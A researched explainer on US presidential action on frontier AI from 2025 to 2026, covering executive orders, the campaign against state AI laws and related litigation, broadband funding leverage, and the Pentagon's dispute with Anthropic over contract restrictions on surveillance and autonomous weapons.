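# US executive action on frontier AI under the second Trump administration, and its lessons

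## Presidential powers over AI companies and the record since January 2025

US executive action on artificial intelligence consists of decisions about AI and its developers that the president and the officials under him make using powers they already hold. Since Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, it has been the federal government's main way of dealing with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. A handful of private companies build these models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Congress has passed no general law about frontier models, no federal agency licenses them, and no statute requires developers to show the government a new model before release. A president who wants to change what these companies do must therefore rely on other powers, usually from a statute that Congress wrote for something other than AI.

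### What a president can do without a new law

The most familiar instrument is the executive order, a written instruction from the president to federal agencies. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), a Congressional Research Service guide, says that neither the Constitution nor any statute defines executive orders, though it is widely accepted that presidents may issue them. Under a procedure set by President Kennedy in 1962, a draft goes to the White House budget office, which collects comments from affected agencies, then to the Justice Department, which checks that it is legal, and then to the president. The law does not penalize skipping these steps, and presidents have skipped them for important orders. A president does not have to publish a proposal and take public comments first, as an agency normally must before issuing a regulation, so an order can follow within days of the event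 that prompted it.

Executive orders on AI have mostly directed agencies rather than companies. The White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025), which Trump signed on January 23, 2025, is typical. It gave his advisers 180 days to write an AI action plan, ordered a review of everything agencies had done under his predecessor's AI order, and gave the budget office 60 days to revise two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI. It required nothing of developers. A closing clause, standard in such documents, denies outsiders any right to enforce the order in court. Orders of this kind affect companies later, through the contracts, investigations and licences of the agencies that carry them out.

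The government can also set terms for AI companies because it is a large customer. In July 2025 Trump signed an order titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". The AI Action Plan, which the White House published the same day, recommended that agencies contract only with developers of frontier language models who keep their systems objective and free of top-down ideological bias. A developer can refuse such terms and give up the sale, but that is costly if its other customers also work for the government. The law also limits how the government can use its purchasing power. Richards cites a 1996 case in which the federal appeals court in Washington struck down an order barring the government from contracting with employers who permanently replace lawful strikers.

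Companies have less choice under security and export statutes. Under the Defense Production Act, the president may require firms to put national defence contracts ahead of other work, and may allocate materials and services. Trump invoked it in April 2020 to keep meat and poultry plants open during the Covid-19 pandemic, a use far removed from weapons production. Under a separate statute, the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, can exclude risky suppliers. The Commerce Department can require companies to obtain a licence before exporting certain technologies. In 2026 the Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the Commerce Department sent the company an export-control letter.

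The president or his appointees choose who holds the relevant offices, and those choices matter a good deal. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier models in partnership with developers. Its usefulness therefore depends on whether the companies trust its staff and whether the rest of the government listens to them, and a change of director can affect both.

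Presidents can also ask companies to make voluntary commitments. On September 29, 2026, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as voluntary. The vice president used the occasion to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms less favorably as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A company that breaks a voluntary promise faces no statutory penalty for the breach, but it has to consider that the president also controls federal contracts and export licences. This can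 put more pressure to comply on a developer with a great deal of federal business than on a small one.

The last of these powers is litigation. The Justice Department can sue and prosecute under existing law, and the president can set its priorities. Under Trump's December 2025 order, the department formed a group to challenge state AI laws. In June 2026, he ordered the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. The administration can also choose to limit enforcement. In the Action Plan, Trump's advisers called for a review of investigations that the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection and competition regulator, had opened under President Biden, to drop legal theories that "unduly burden AI innovation".

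### Where these powers stop

An executive order has legal force only if the Constitution or an act of Congress authorizes it. The leading case is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike from disrupting production. The companies sued, and the Supreme Court held the seizure unconstitutional because neither a statute nor the Constitution authorized it.

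As Richards explains, judges now rely more on a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson than on the majority opinion in that case. Jackson measured presidential power against what Congress had done. A president's power is greatest when he acts with Congress's express or implied authorization. If Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, he is in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight", where the result is likely to depend more on events than on legal theory. A president who acts against Congress's will has only his own constitutional powers, minus any powers Congress has over the subject. Jackson put Truman in this weakest position because Congress had provided ways to seize plants and Truman had used none of them.

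Under this framework, an order requiring AI developers to obtain approval before releasing a model, with no statute behind it, would at best fall in the "zone of twilight," where the president's authority is uncertain. Trump has not issued such an order, and his June 2026 order expressly states that nothing in it authorizes mandatory licensing. Conditions on federal money raise a similar problem because Congress holds the spending power. In 2018 a federal appeals court held that Trump could not, on his own authority, withhold grants from cities that limited their cooperation with immigration enforcement. That precedent is relevant to AI because the Action Plan recommends limiting AI-related funding for states whose AI rules might make the funding less effective.

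Courts defer more to presidents on national security and foreign affairs. In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), the Supreme Court upheld restrictions on entry from several countries under a broadly worded immigration statute, and declined to closely examine how persuasive the president's reasons were. Richards notes that a purely domestic order might get less deference. An administration therefore has a legal reason, besides any factual one, to present a dispute with an AI company as a security matter. But deference has limits even in foreign affairs. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Court refused to enforce a presidential memorandum on an international court's ruling because neither the Constitution nor a statute authorized it.

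Agencies face a separate check under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which governs how they act and lets courts set aside agency action that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". In practice, this means that the agency lacked adequate reasons. The Supreme Court held in 1992 that the act does not allow direct review of the president's own actions, so opponents of an order usually sue the officials who carry it out.

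The standard modern statement of that test is in a 1983 case, *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm*. The federal road-safety agency had scrapped a requirement that new cars have airbags or automatic seat belts, reasoning that the seat belts might not do much good. It had never explained why it did not simply require airbags, and the Supreme Court sent the matter back. An agency must examine the relevant evidence and explain how the facts it found support its choice. It fails if it ignores an important side of the problem, relies on factors that Congress did not want it to consider, or gives a reason that contradicts its own evidence. Judges review the reasons the agency gave when it acted, not arguments its lawyers add later, and they are not supposed to ask whether they would have made the same choice. An agency that loses can often reach the same result again with a better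 explanation, so a company's victory may be temporary.

A company may also bring constitutional claims, arguing that officials punished it for its speech in violation of the First Amendment, or took away its liberty or property without the notice and hearing that due process requires. Richards reports that procedural challenges to executive orders themselves have had little success, which is another reason for plaintiffs to contest the agency's later decision. All of these claims require a plaintiff whom the government has injured. A company that agrees to a request, even reluctantly, will find it hard to show injury, so courts may never examine some of the most informal uses of presidential power.

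The next president can revoke an order by signing another. For example, in 1992 the first President Bush ordered most federal contractors to post a notice that employees need not join a union. President Clinton revoked that order in 1993, the second President Bush revoked Clinton's order in 2001, and President Obama revoked Bush's in 2009. Congress can also cancel the effect of an order that rests on power Congress had delegated, and it can make an order more durable by writing it into a statute.

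### The starting point in 2025

Trump's first step on AI was a revocation of this kind. On January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, he revoked President Biden's Executive Order 14110 as one item in a long list of rescissions, according to the notes to the US Code in Counsel Stack's *Definitions*. AI Law Wiki's *Executive Order 14179* mistakenly attributes the revocation to Trump's order of January 23. It describes Biden's order, issued on October 30, 2023, as a broad set of safety, security and civil rights requirements for AI systems. The order's firmest provision relied on the Defense Production Act to require developers training models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations to report on that training and their safety test results to the government.

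Agencies had spent more than a year acting on Biden's instructions, and the policies and rules they made remained in place after the revocation. In the January 23 order, Trump told his advisers to find any that might obstruct a new policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Agencies were then to suspend, revise or rescind them as the law allowed, and to grant every available exemption until they had done so. Biden's order on AI infrastructure, signed six days before he left office, stayed in force until July 23, 2025, when Trump replaced it with one on faster permits for data centres.

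On that same July day, the White House published the action plan, titled *Winning the Race*. *Trump's Plan for AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes the plan as having a "clear deregulatory stance". The text archived in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) supports that description. The plan's first recommendations are to ask businesses which federal regulations hinder AI and to have every agency identify, revise or repeal such rules. It describes Biden's order as the forerunner of an onerous regime and calls AI too important to "smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". Because the plan is a list of recommended actions, most of it needed a further order, contract rule or agency decision to take effect.

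The plan also covers more than deregulation. It acknowledges that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, and it recommends government research on interpretability, the study of how models work inside. It warns that the most powerful systems may soon pose new risks in cyberattacks and in the making of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, and it proposes that CAISI evaluate frontier systems for these risks in partnership with the developers.

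### The main actions to December 2026

The government publishes a dated list of AI orders and fact sheets on the web page *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*. The law firm Ropes & Gray covers much the same sequence up to June 2026. The table adds the decisions about Anthropic and the events of the following autumn.

| Date | Action | Form |
|---|---|---|
| January 20, 2025 | Trump revokes Biden's 2023 AI order | Executive order |
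| January 23, 2025 | Trump orders an AI action plan and a review of agencies' earlier AI policies | Executive order |
| April 23, 2025 | Trump promotes AI education for young people | Executive order |
| June 2025 | The Commerce Department renames the US AI Safety Institute as CAISI | Departmental decision |
| July 23, 2025 | The White House publishes the AI Action Plan | Policy plan |
| July 23, 2025 | Trump acts on "woke AI" in government, AI exports and data-centre permits | Three executive orders |
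| November 24, 2025 | Trump launches the Genesis Mission, a programme on AI for science | Executive order |
| December 11, 2025 | Trump directs agencies to challenge state AI laws | Executive order |
| Early 2026 | The Pentagon designates Anthropic a supply-chain risk | Finding about one supplier |
| March 2026 | The White House proposes a single national AI standard | Recommendations to Congress |
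| June 2, 2026 | Trump sets up voluntary government access to frontier models before release | Executive order |
| June 5, 2026 | Trump signs a directive on AI in the national security agencies | Presidential directive |
| June 12, 2026 | The Commerce Department sends Anthropic an export-control letter | Letter to one company |
| September 29, 2026 | Trump makes "Super Intelligence" the federal term for AI; six companies sign an accord | Executive order and voluntary accord |
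| October 2026 | The White House announces the Super Intelligence Force, with the director of national intelligence in charge | Task force |

Congress also acted through the One Big Beautiful Bill Act of July 4, 2025, which, according to Ropes & Gray, restricted foreign influence in the AI supply chain and tightened domestic sourcing rules. Those provisions concern where companies get their money and components and do not address how developers should test or release models.

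Over this period, the administration's stated policy moved from removing rules to seeking early access to models. The July 2025 Action Plan said that whether and how to release a model was fundamentally up to its developer. Eleven months later, Trump asked developers to give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before other selected partners. *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026) treats this as a sharp break. That is fair as a description of the procedures, although the plan had already proposed testing models by agreement with developers.

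### General rules and decisions about one firm

Most entries in the table set policy for a whole class of agencies, companies or states, but the designation and the June 12 letter each concerned only Anthropic. An ad hoc decision is one that officials make about a single company, model or person without first publishing a general rule. Such a decision may be lawful and right, but it raises questions that a general rule does not.

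For more than a century, American courts have treated government action that singles people out differently from action that applies generally. In *Londoner v. Denver* (1908), the Supreme Court held that landowners were entitled to a hearing when the city charged each of them a particular share of the cost of paving a street. Seven years later, in *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization*, it held that no such hearing was required when Colorado raised the taxable value of all property in Denver by 40 percent. A large group affected by a measure can fight it through elections, but a person whom officials have singled out has much less hope of doing so and needs a chance to answer the case against him.

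For an AI developer, the main practical difference is whether it knows the rule in advance. If it does, it can design its products and contracts around the rule and check whether officials hold its competitors to the same terms. Under an ad hoc decision, it learns the standard only when officials apply it, and its competitors have to guess what the decision implies for them. Outsiders also find it harder to tell a security judgement from favouritism or a grudge. The administration denies any such motive. In its fact sheet on the June 2026 order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the White House says it is not in the business of "picking winners and losers", a claim that would be easier to check if the rule were published.

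Deciding case by case is easiest to justify when the facts are new. Models change within months, so a regulation that takes a year or two to write may describe systems nobody uses any more. Officials may also be acting on intelligence they cannot publish. These difficulties are a stronger argument against a detailed rule than against having a rule at all. A short rule could state what kind of risk justifies action, which official decides and how to appeal, and leave the technical threshold for later.

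The framework under the June 2026 order is general and public, but the tests for which models count as "covered frontier models" are classified. The director of the National Security Agency, which collects foreign electronic intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive systems, decides which models qualify. The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that a developer may therefore not know in advance whether its model is covered, and the criteria will not go through the public comment that usually accompanies federal standards.

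## The order against state AI laws

On December 11, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directs federal agencies to oppose state AI laws that the administration considers too burdensome. States had been legislating on AI while Congress had not, and California had enacted more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025). Supporters of a single national standard had already sought a moratorium on state AI laws in Congress, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip it from the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. Trump's order pursued much the same aim with powers the president already had.

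### What Trump told the agencies to do

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), begins with Trump's reasons. He argues that fifty sets of rules make compliance harder, particularly for start-ups, and that some states intrude on interstate commerce by regulating beyond their borders. He also accuses states of making companies build ideological bias into models, citing a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination" that he says may force models to produce false results. He then declares a policy of a "minimally burdensome" national framework. The rest of the order uses that phrase as the standard for state laws but never defines it.

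The attorney general had 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the policy. The commerce secretary had 90 days, until March 11, 2026, to publish an evaluation of existing state laws, identifying the "onerous" ones and those the task force should look at. The evaluation had to identify at least the laws that make models alter truthful outputs and those that may compel companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. The disclosure clause matters most for frontier models, since state laws on those models mostly require companies to publish and report information.

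Trump also used federal money as leverage. The Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment programme (BEAD) is a $42 billion fund created in 2021 to connect places that lack good internet service, and about $21 billion of it remained after the first round of state proposals. Trump told the Commerce Department to make states with onerous AI laws ineligible for "non-deployment funds", the part that states may spend on things other than building networks. He told other agencies to consider similar conditions on their discretionary grants. A state that already had an objectionable law could still qualify by signing a binding agreement not to enforce it during the grant period.

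The order also told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which oversees telephone and broadcast services, to consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules. The FCC's 90-day deadline would start only when the Commerce list came out. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had until March 11 to explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that require changes to a model's truthful output. The order also told two White House advisers to draft a national framework for Congress to enact.

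The order's exceptions apply only to that legislative draft. They bar the advisers from proposing to override otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, on most data-centre infrastructure, or on a state's own purchase and use of AI. The order does not stop the task force from challenging a child-safety law. The White House said it would not target state laws meant to prevent fraud or protect consumers and children, according to *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press story on ABC News. Officials can withdraw that assurance without amending the order.

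### Why the order leaves state laws in force

The Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes the Constitution, acts of Congress and treaties override conflicting state law, which lawyers call preemption. A federal regulation can also preempt state law if Congress gave the agency the power to issue it, but a president's instructions to his own officials cannot. Congress had passed no general AI statute for Trump to enforce against the states. Some news outlets still reported that he had blocked state AI laws, and Techdirt's *Trump Pretends To Block State AI Laws; Media Pretends That’s Legal* (2025) attacked that mistake the next day.

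The law firm Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* contrasts the order with the Airline Deregulation Act, in which Congress limited what states could regulate. The administration is instead seeking similar uniformity through lawsuits and coordination among agencies. The firm's *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* adds that even a published Commerce list would not invalidate any state law. The Justice Department would still have to sue and win an injunction, which could take months or years. The firm advised companies to keep complying with state laws in the meantime, including those of California and Texas.

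### How strong the legal arguments are

The Constitution gives Congress power over trade among the states. Courts infer from this that a state may not discriminate against outside businesses or place excessive burdens on interstate trade, even where Congress has passed no law. The administration has a reasonable factual basis for invoking this rule, because developers usually offer the same model nationwide and a California law can change what people in Ohio use. But in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although most of the affected farms were in other states. The Court held that large effects elsewhere do not by themselves make a state law invalid. An AI law that applies equally to local and outside developers looks much like the pork law. Discrimination against outsiders would be especially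 hard to show in California, where Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are based.

A preemption claim requires a valid federal rule that conflicts with the state law, and few federal rules deal with AI. In July 2026, almost four months late, the FTC (2026) voted 2–0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. The FTC reasons that AI companies lead customers to expect output that serves the customers' own purposes as accurately as the technology allows. On this view, a company that secretly steers a model toward an ideological goal deceives its customers, which Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids. The FTC argues that the Act therefore impliedly preempts any state law that compels such steering.

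The weak point of this theory is that disclosure could let a developer obey both the state and the commission, which would remove most of the conflict. The FTC accepts that a company can avoid liability by stating truthfully and prominently what its model aims to do, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026). The firm notes that state rules on transparency, risk management and discrimination can arguably coexist with truthful disclosure. It also says the commission would likely reply that a state law can be preempted if it obstructs the purpose of a federal one, even when a company could obey both. Fear of liability under state law might lead developers to make changes that are difficult to disclose fully.

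Advocacy groups were less receptive. EPIC (2026), a privacy organization, told the commission it was untrue that companies may deceive customers by complying with state AI laws. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, and its co-signers argued in EFF (2026) that the FTC cannot preempt state laws that Congress has left standing. They also said the proposal would make the commission an arbiter of speech, in breach of the First Amendment. That objection is awkward for the administration because its order accuses states of violating the same amendment. Even a final statement would not settle the matter, because judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute after *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024).

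Whether the administration can attach its AI condition to broadband grants depends on what Congress authorized. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court allowed Congress to withhold a small share of highway money from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol. Congress wrote that condition itself, and it concerned road safety. Trump's condition comes from the president and concerns a subject that the broadband statute does not mention. The administration can answer that the statute gives officials some discretion over leftover money and that the order goes only as far as federal law allows. Trump also tried to connect AI rules to broadband by telling the Commerce Department to describe how fragmented AI rules threaten broadband projects. A court might find that connection strained, particularly after the 2018 appeals court ruling against withholding grants from cities over immigration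 enforcement.

### The task force and its court cases

The attorney general created the task force on January 9, 2026, one day before the deadline. The Justice Department's memo, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), makes the attorney general or a designee the chair and the associate attorney general the vice chair. The other members come from the Civil Division and the offices of the deputy attorney general, the associate attorney general, and the solicitor general, who represents the government before the Supreme Court. The memo gives no budget or number of lawyers. By September 2026 the attorney general was Todd Blanche, who opposes new AI laws because he considers existing ones sufficient (Charles, 2026, *Attorney General Todd Blanche Rejects New AI Laws*). *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026) describes a separate Justice Department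 task force that has coordinated criminal and civil enforcement involving AI since November.

The Justice Department's first intervention against a state AI law was in Colorado. Colorado's AI Act, passed in 2024 and due to take effect on June 30, 2026, was the only state law Trump had singled out in his order. xAI, the SpaceX subsidiary that makes the Grok chatbot, had sued to block the act, and the department intervened on xAI's side on April 24 (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, 2026). When Axios asked whether this was the task force's work, the department did not say (*Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*, 2026).

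The order mentions interstate commerce and preemption as grounds for a challenge, but the Justice Department relied on the Equal Protection Clause, which requires states to treat people equally under the law. Colorado required companies to prevent disparate impact, meaning worse results for one race or sex even when nobody intends them. Federal lawyers argued that developers could meet this duty only by taking race and sex into account, and that the Act made matters worse by exempting some discrimination meant to increase diversity. The argument is ambitious because a broad ruling for the department could also cast doubt on the disparate-impact liability that Congress wrote into federal employment law in 1991.

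xAI, the Justice Department and Colorado's attorney general jointly asked the court to suspend the deadlines because legislators might replace the Act, and a magistrate judge agreed on April 27. His order protected companies from penalties for violations that occurred up to 14 days after a ruling on an injunction (Bloomberg Government, *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction*, 2026). xAI was to request that injunction or amend its complaint within 28 days of Colorado adopting new rules or a new law, according to HR Dive (2026). By May 9 both chambers had passed a replacement, SB 26-189, which AlgeriaTech (2026) describes as a much narrower law about automated decision-making technology. There is no reported ruling on the equal protection claim.

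Colorado's retreat is the best evidence that the order had an effect, but it is hard to say how much the order contributed. xAI had sued before the federal government got involved, and the parties were already citing a possible new law in April. Lawmakers elsewhere had also been backing away from broad rules on AI bias, often after governors objected. The department gained a weaker statute in one state, but no precedent to use against other states. The FTC's July proposal still used Colorado as its main example, although the state had already repealed the original rules (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*). The commission argued that the revised law could still hold AI companies liable for discrimination by their customers.

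The department was more cautious in Minnesota. Legislators there had voted 197 to 1 to ban AI "nudification", the creation of fake nude or sexual images of real people. xAI sued on July 27, 2026, five days before the law took effect, arguing that it violated the First Amendment. On August 18 the Justice Department filed a statement of interest, which lets the government comment on a case without becoming a party. The department took no position on the injunction xAI wanted, according to The Next Web's *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota’s nudify ban*.

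In its filing, the Justice Department invoked Trump's order and argued that Minnesota had gone further than federal law on intimate images. Its example was an AI-generated picture of a shirtless man in a swimming pool, which the state law would cover and the federal law would not, as Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reports. This is a fair criticism of the drafting, but it does not show preemption, because a state may generally regulate more conduct than Congress has unless the two laws conflict or Congress has reserved the field. The filing is also hard to reconcile with the assurance about laws that protect children, since Minnesota's attorney general defends the ban partly as a way to fight child sexual abuse material.

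On September 4 the court refused to block the law. It found that the balance of harms and the public interest "tips steeply in favor of the State", according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office in *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). The judge also held it against xAI that the company had waited almost three months after the law's enactment to sue. The ruling left the ban in force during the lawsuit but did not finally decide whether it is constitutional.

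### The Commerce list and the broadband money

The Commerce Department missed the March 11 deadline for both its list and its broadband notice, as Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported in April. A White House official said then that more progress would follow in the coming weeks and months, but there is no public sign that the list has appeared. Without it, the FCC's 90 days have not begun, and the broadband condition has no official set of states to apply to. Legal caution may be one reason for the delay, since Axios noted that agencies had little time to devise novel policies that could survive in court. Politics may be another, because an honest list of burdensome laws might include some from Republican states.

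The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce agency that runs BEAD, announced on March 6 that it needed more time to review comments, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026). In June its head promised Congress guidance by the end of the summer. Roll Call's *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants* (2026) reports that on September 3 the agency announced another round of network construction and deferred its guidance on other uses of the money because it first wanted a better idea of what the new round would cost.

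Broadband Breakfast's *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (2026) reports that the new construction round allows up to 97 days for settling which homes qualify, then 90 for bidding and 90 for federal review, which together would run into June 2027. It also cites an outside estimate that construction could cost between $5.6 billion and $9.3 billion. Trump's order makes states with onerous AI laws ineligible only for non-deployment money, so the new round leaves him less money to use as leverage.

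Six senators from both parties were still asking for the guidance at the end of September (Keith 2026, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*). California accepted its broadband grant by early November. It disputed some federal conditions, but the reported disagreement was over net neutrality and telephone carriers' duty to serve every customer (Neenan 2026, *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions*). There is no report of a state losing broadband money because of an AI law, but nobody has withdrawn the threat, so states still have to allow for the possibility.

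### What the states did next

State legislators introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, and Republicans sponsored some of them, a policy director at the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press. Many of the bills were narrower than earlier proposals and dealt with subjects such as children's use of chatbots or employers' use of AI. The sponsor of an Illinois bill on frontier models dismissed Trump's threat, saying the state was "pretty independent."

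California, New York and Illinois now have laws on frontier models that focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and gives developers with annual revenue above $500 million 72 hours to report incidents, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois went further in July 2026 by enacting SB 315, which requires annual independent audits from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), called this the first such requirement in any state.

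The FTC's theory fits these laws poorly, because a duty to publish a safety plan does not make a model give false answers. A First Amendment claim that they compel speech would fit better, and Trump's instructions for the Commerce list seem to anticipate one. No federal suit against any of the three is publicly known. Illinois lawmakers passed their bill almost unanimously after the administration had intervened in Colorado, so the order evidently did not deter them, including the Republicans.

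The order may have had more influence in states where the administration also had party ties. White House staff contacted legislators in Republican states to get AI bills changed, which Axios described as an improvised substitute for a federal policy. These contacts could have softened or stopped bills without a lawsuit or loss of funds. The total number of bills does not measure how often this happened, because it includes weak bills and leaves out those that legislators chose not to introduce.

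### The legislative framework in Congress

The White House sent Congress its framework on March 20, 2026. It covers child safety and privacy, the use of copyrighted work to train AI, protection from liability, and preemption of state laws, according to the law firm Proskauer's *State AI Laws*. The administration wanted a law by the end of the year. Axios described the four-page document as more a list of priorities than a concrete plan, and predicted that Republicans would struggle to fit everything into one bill that both parties could support.

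A draft bill circulating that spring would have preempted conflicting state laws, except those giving minors greater protection (Faegre Drinker, 2026). In June two House members, one from each party, released a draft that would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks in exchange for a three-year ban on states making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models," according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Prominent members of both parties harshly criticized the draft within days.

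In September a bipartisan group of 26 state attorneys general urged Congress to immediately set up a comprehensive regulatory framework for AI development (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI*, 2026). The White House also wants a federal law, but Trump called in his order for one that regulates as little as possible. By early December 2026 Congress had not enacted the framework. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, and the White House will then need their votes for any preemption law.

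## How the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk

The government can influence AI models more directly when it is the customer. In his July 2025 order on "woke AI", Trump told agencies to buy only language models that met two conditions. A model had to answer factual questions truthfully, and its developer could not deliberately build partisan judgements into its answers unless users asked for them or could easily see them. New contracts had to include both conditions. If a developer broke them and did not fix the problem in a reasonable time, the agency could end the contract and charge the developer for removing the model. Trump allowed exceptions for national security systems.

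Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set similar terms for the military in *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (2026), a memorandum he sent to Pentagon leaders on January 9. He ruled out models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers, and wanted models free of usage restrictions that could limit lawful military work. He gave officials 180 days to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services, which lets the government use a model for any legal purpose even if the developer's usage policy prohibits it. He also wanted new models in service within 30 days of their public release, and wrote that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". An imperfectly aligned model does not reliably do what people intend.

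The "any lawful use" term applied equally to every supplier. Hegseth's memorandum set no penalty for refusing it, so a developer that refused could expect to lose only its Pentagon business. When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk, a much harsher step than ending a contract.

### The contract and Anthropic's two restrictions

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The fullest account of the relationship is in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), where Judge Rita Lin draws on emails, sworn declarations and internal memos from both sides. Lin ruled mostly for Anthropic, but she identifies the facts that the government did not dispute. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. The Pentagon's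 security agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

Throughout this time, Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon finds and kills people with no human involvement. It allowed many other uses, including foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. Dean Ball, the main staff drafter of Trump's AI Action Plan, told Yascha Mounk in *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI* that both restrictions were in the original 2024 contract and that Trump's appointees kept them when expanding the contract in July 2025. Ball did not help negotiate that deal and later joined a brief supporting Anthropic, but the court record supports his account of the restrictions.

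In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing a new deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, the platform that offers AI models to the Pentagon's three million personnel. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept the "any lawful use" term. Ball attributes the change to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who considered the existing terms too burdensome. Anthropic agreed to give up most of its restrictions but not the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. From December to early March, Michael and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract language.

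Amodei objected to autonomous weapons on practical grounds. He told Michael that Claude could not yet do the job reliably and that a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he argued that existing law had not anticipated what AI makes possible. Ball told Mounk that the government generally needs a warrant to tap someone's phone, but it can buy commercial data about the same person and analyze it, and the law does not count that analysis as surveillance. In the past, following an ordinary person this way would have taken too much of an analyst's time to be worthwhile. AI agents could do it for millions of people at almost no cost, and an "any lawful use" term would permit it.

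The Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, the restrictions would have barely limited its use of Claude, and the disagreement was mostly about who decides how Claude is used. The Pentagon still had some practical reason to object, because "mass surveillance" has no settled definition and officers might have had to argue with a supplier about whether a lawful operation counted.

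### From ultimatum to removal order

On February 24, 2026, Hegseth met Amodei and Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, whose account of the meeting the government does not dispute. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. But he said the Pentagon had other suppliers who had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over it. He did not suggest that Claude was insecure or open to tampering. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the term. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions.

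Some senators called the combination of threats "incoherent and extreme", according to the law firm Venable's *Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns*. The threat to use the Defense Production Act implied that the military needed Claude, while the threat to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk implied that Claude was too dangerous to keep. Both could be true, since an unreliable supplier is most worrying when the buyer depends on it. But it would have been strange to force Anthropic to keep supplying the military if Hegseth feared sabotage.

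Amodei publicly refused on February 26. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted. He had repeatedly offered in private to help it move to another supplier.

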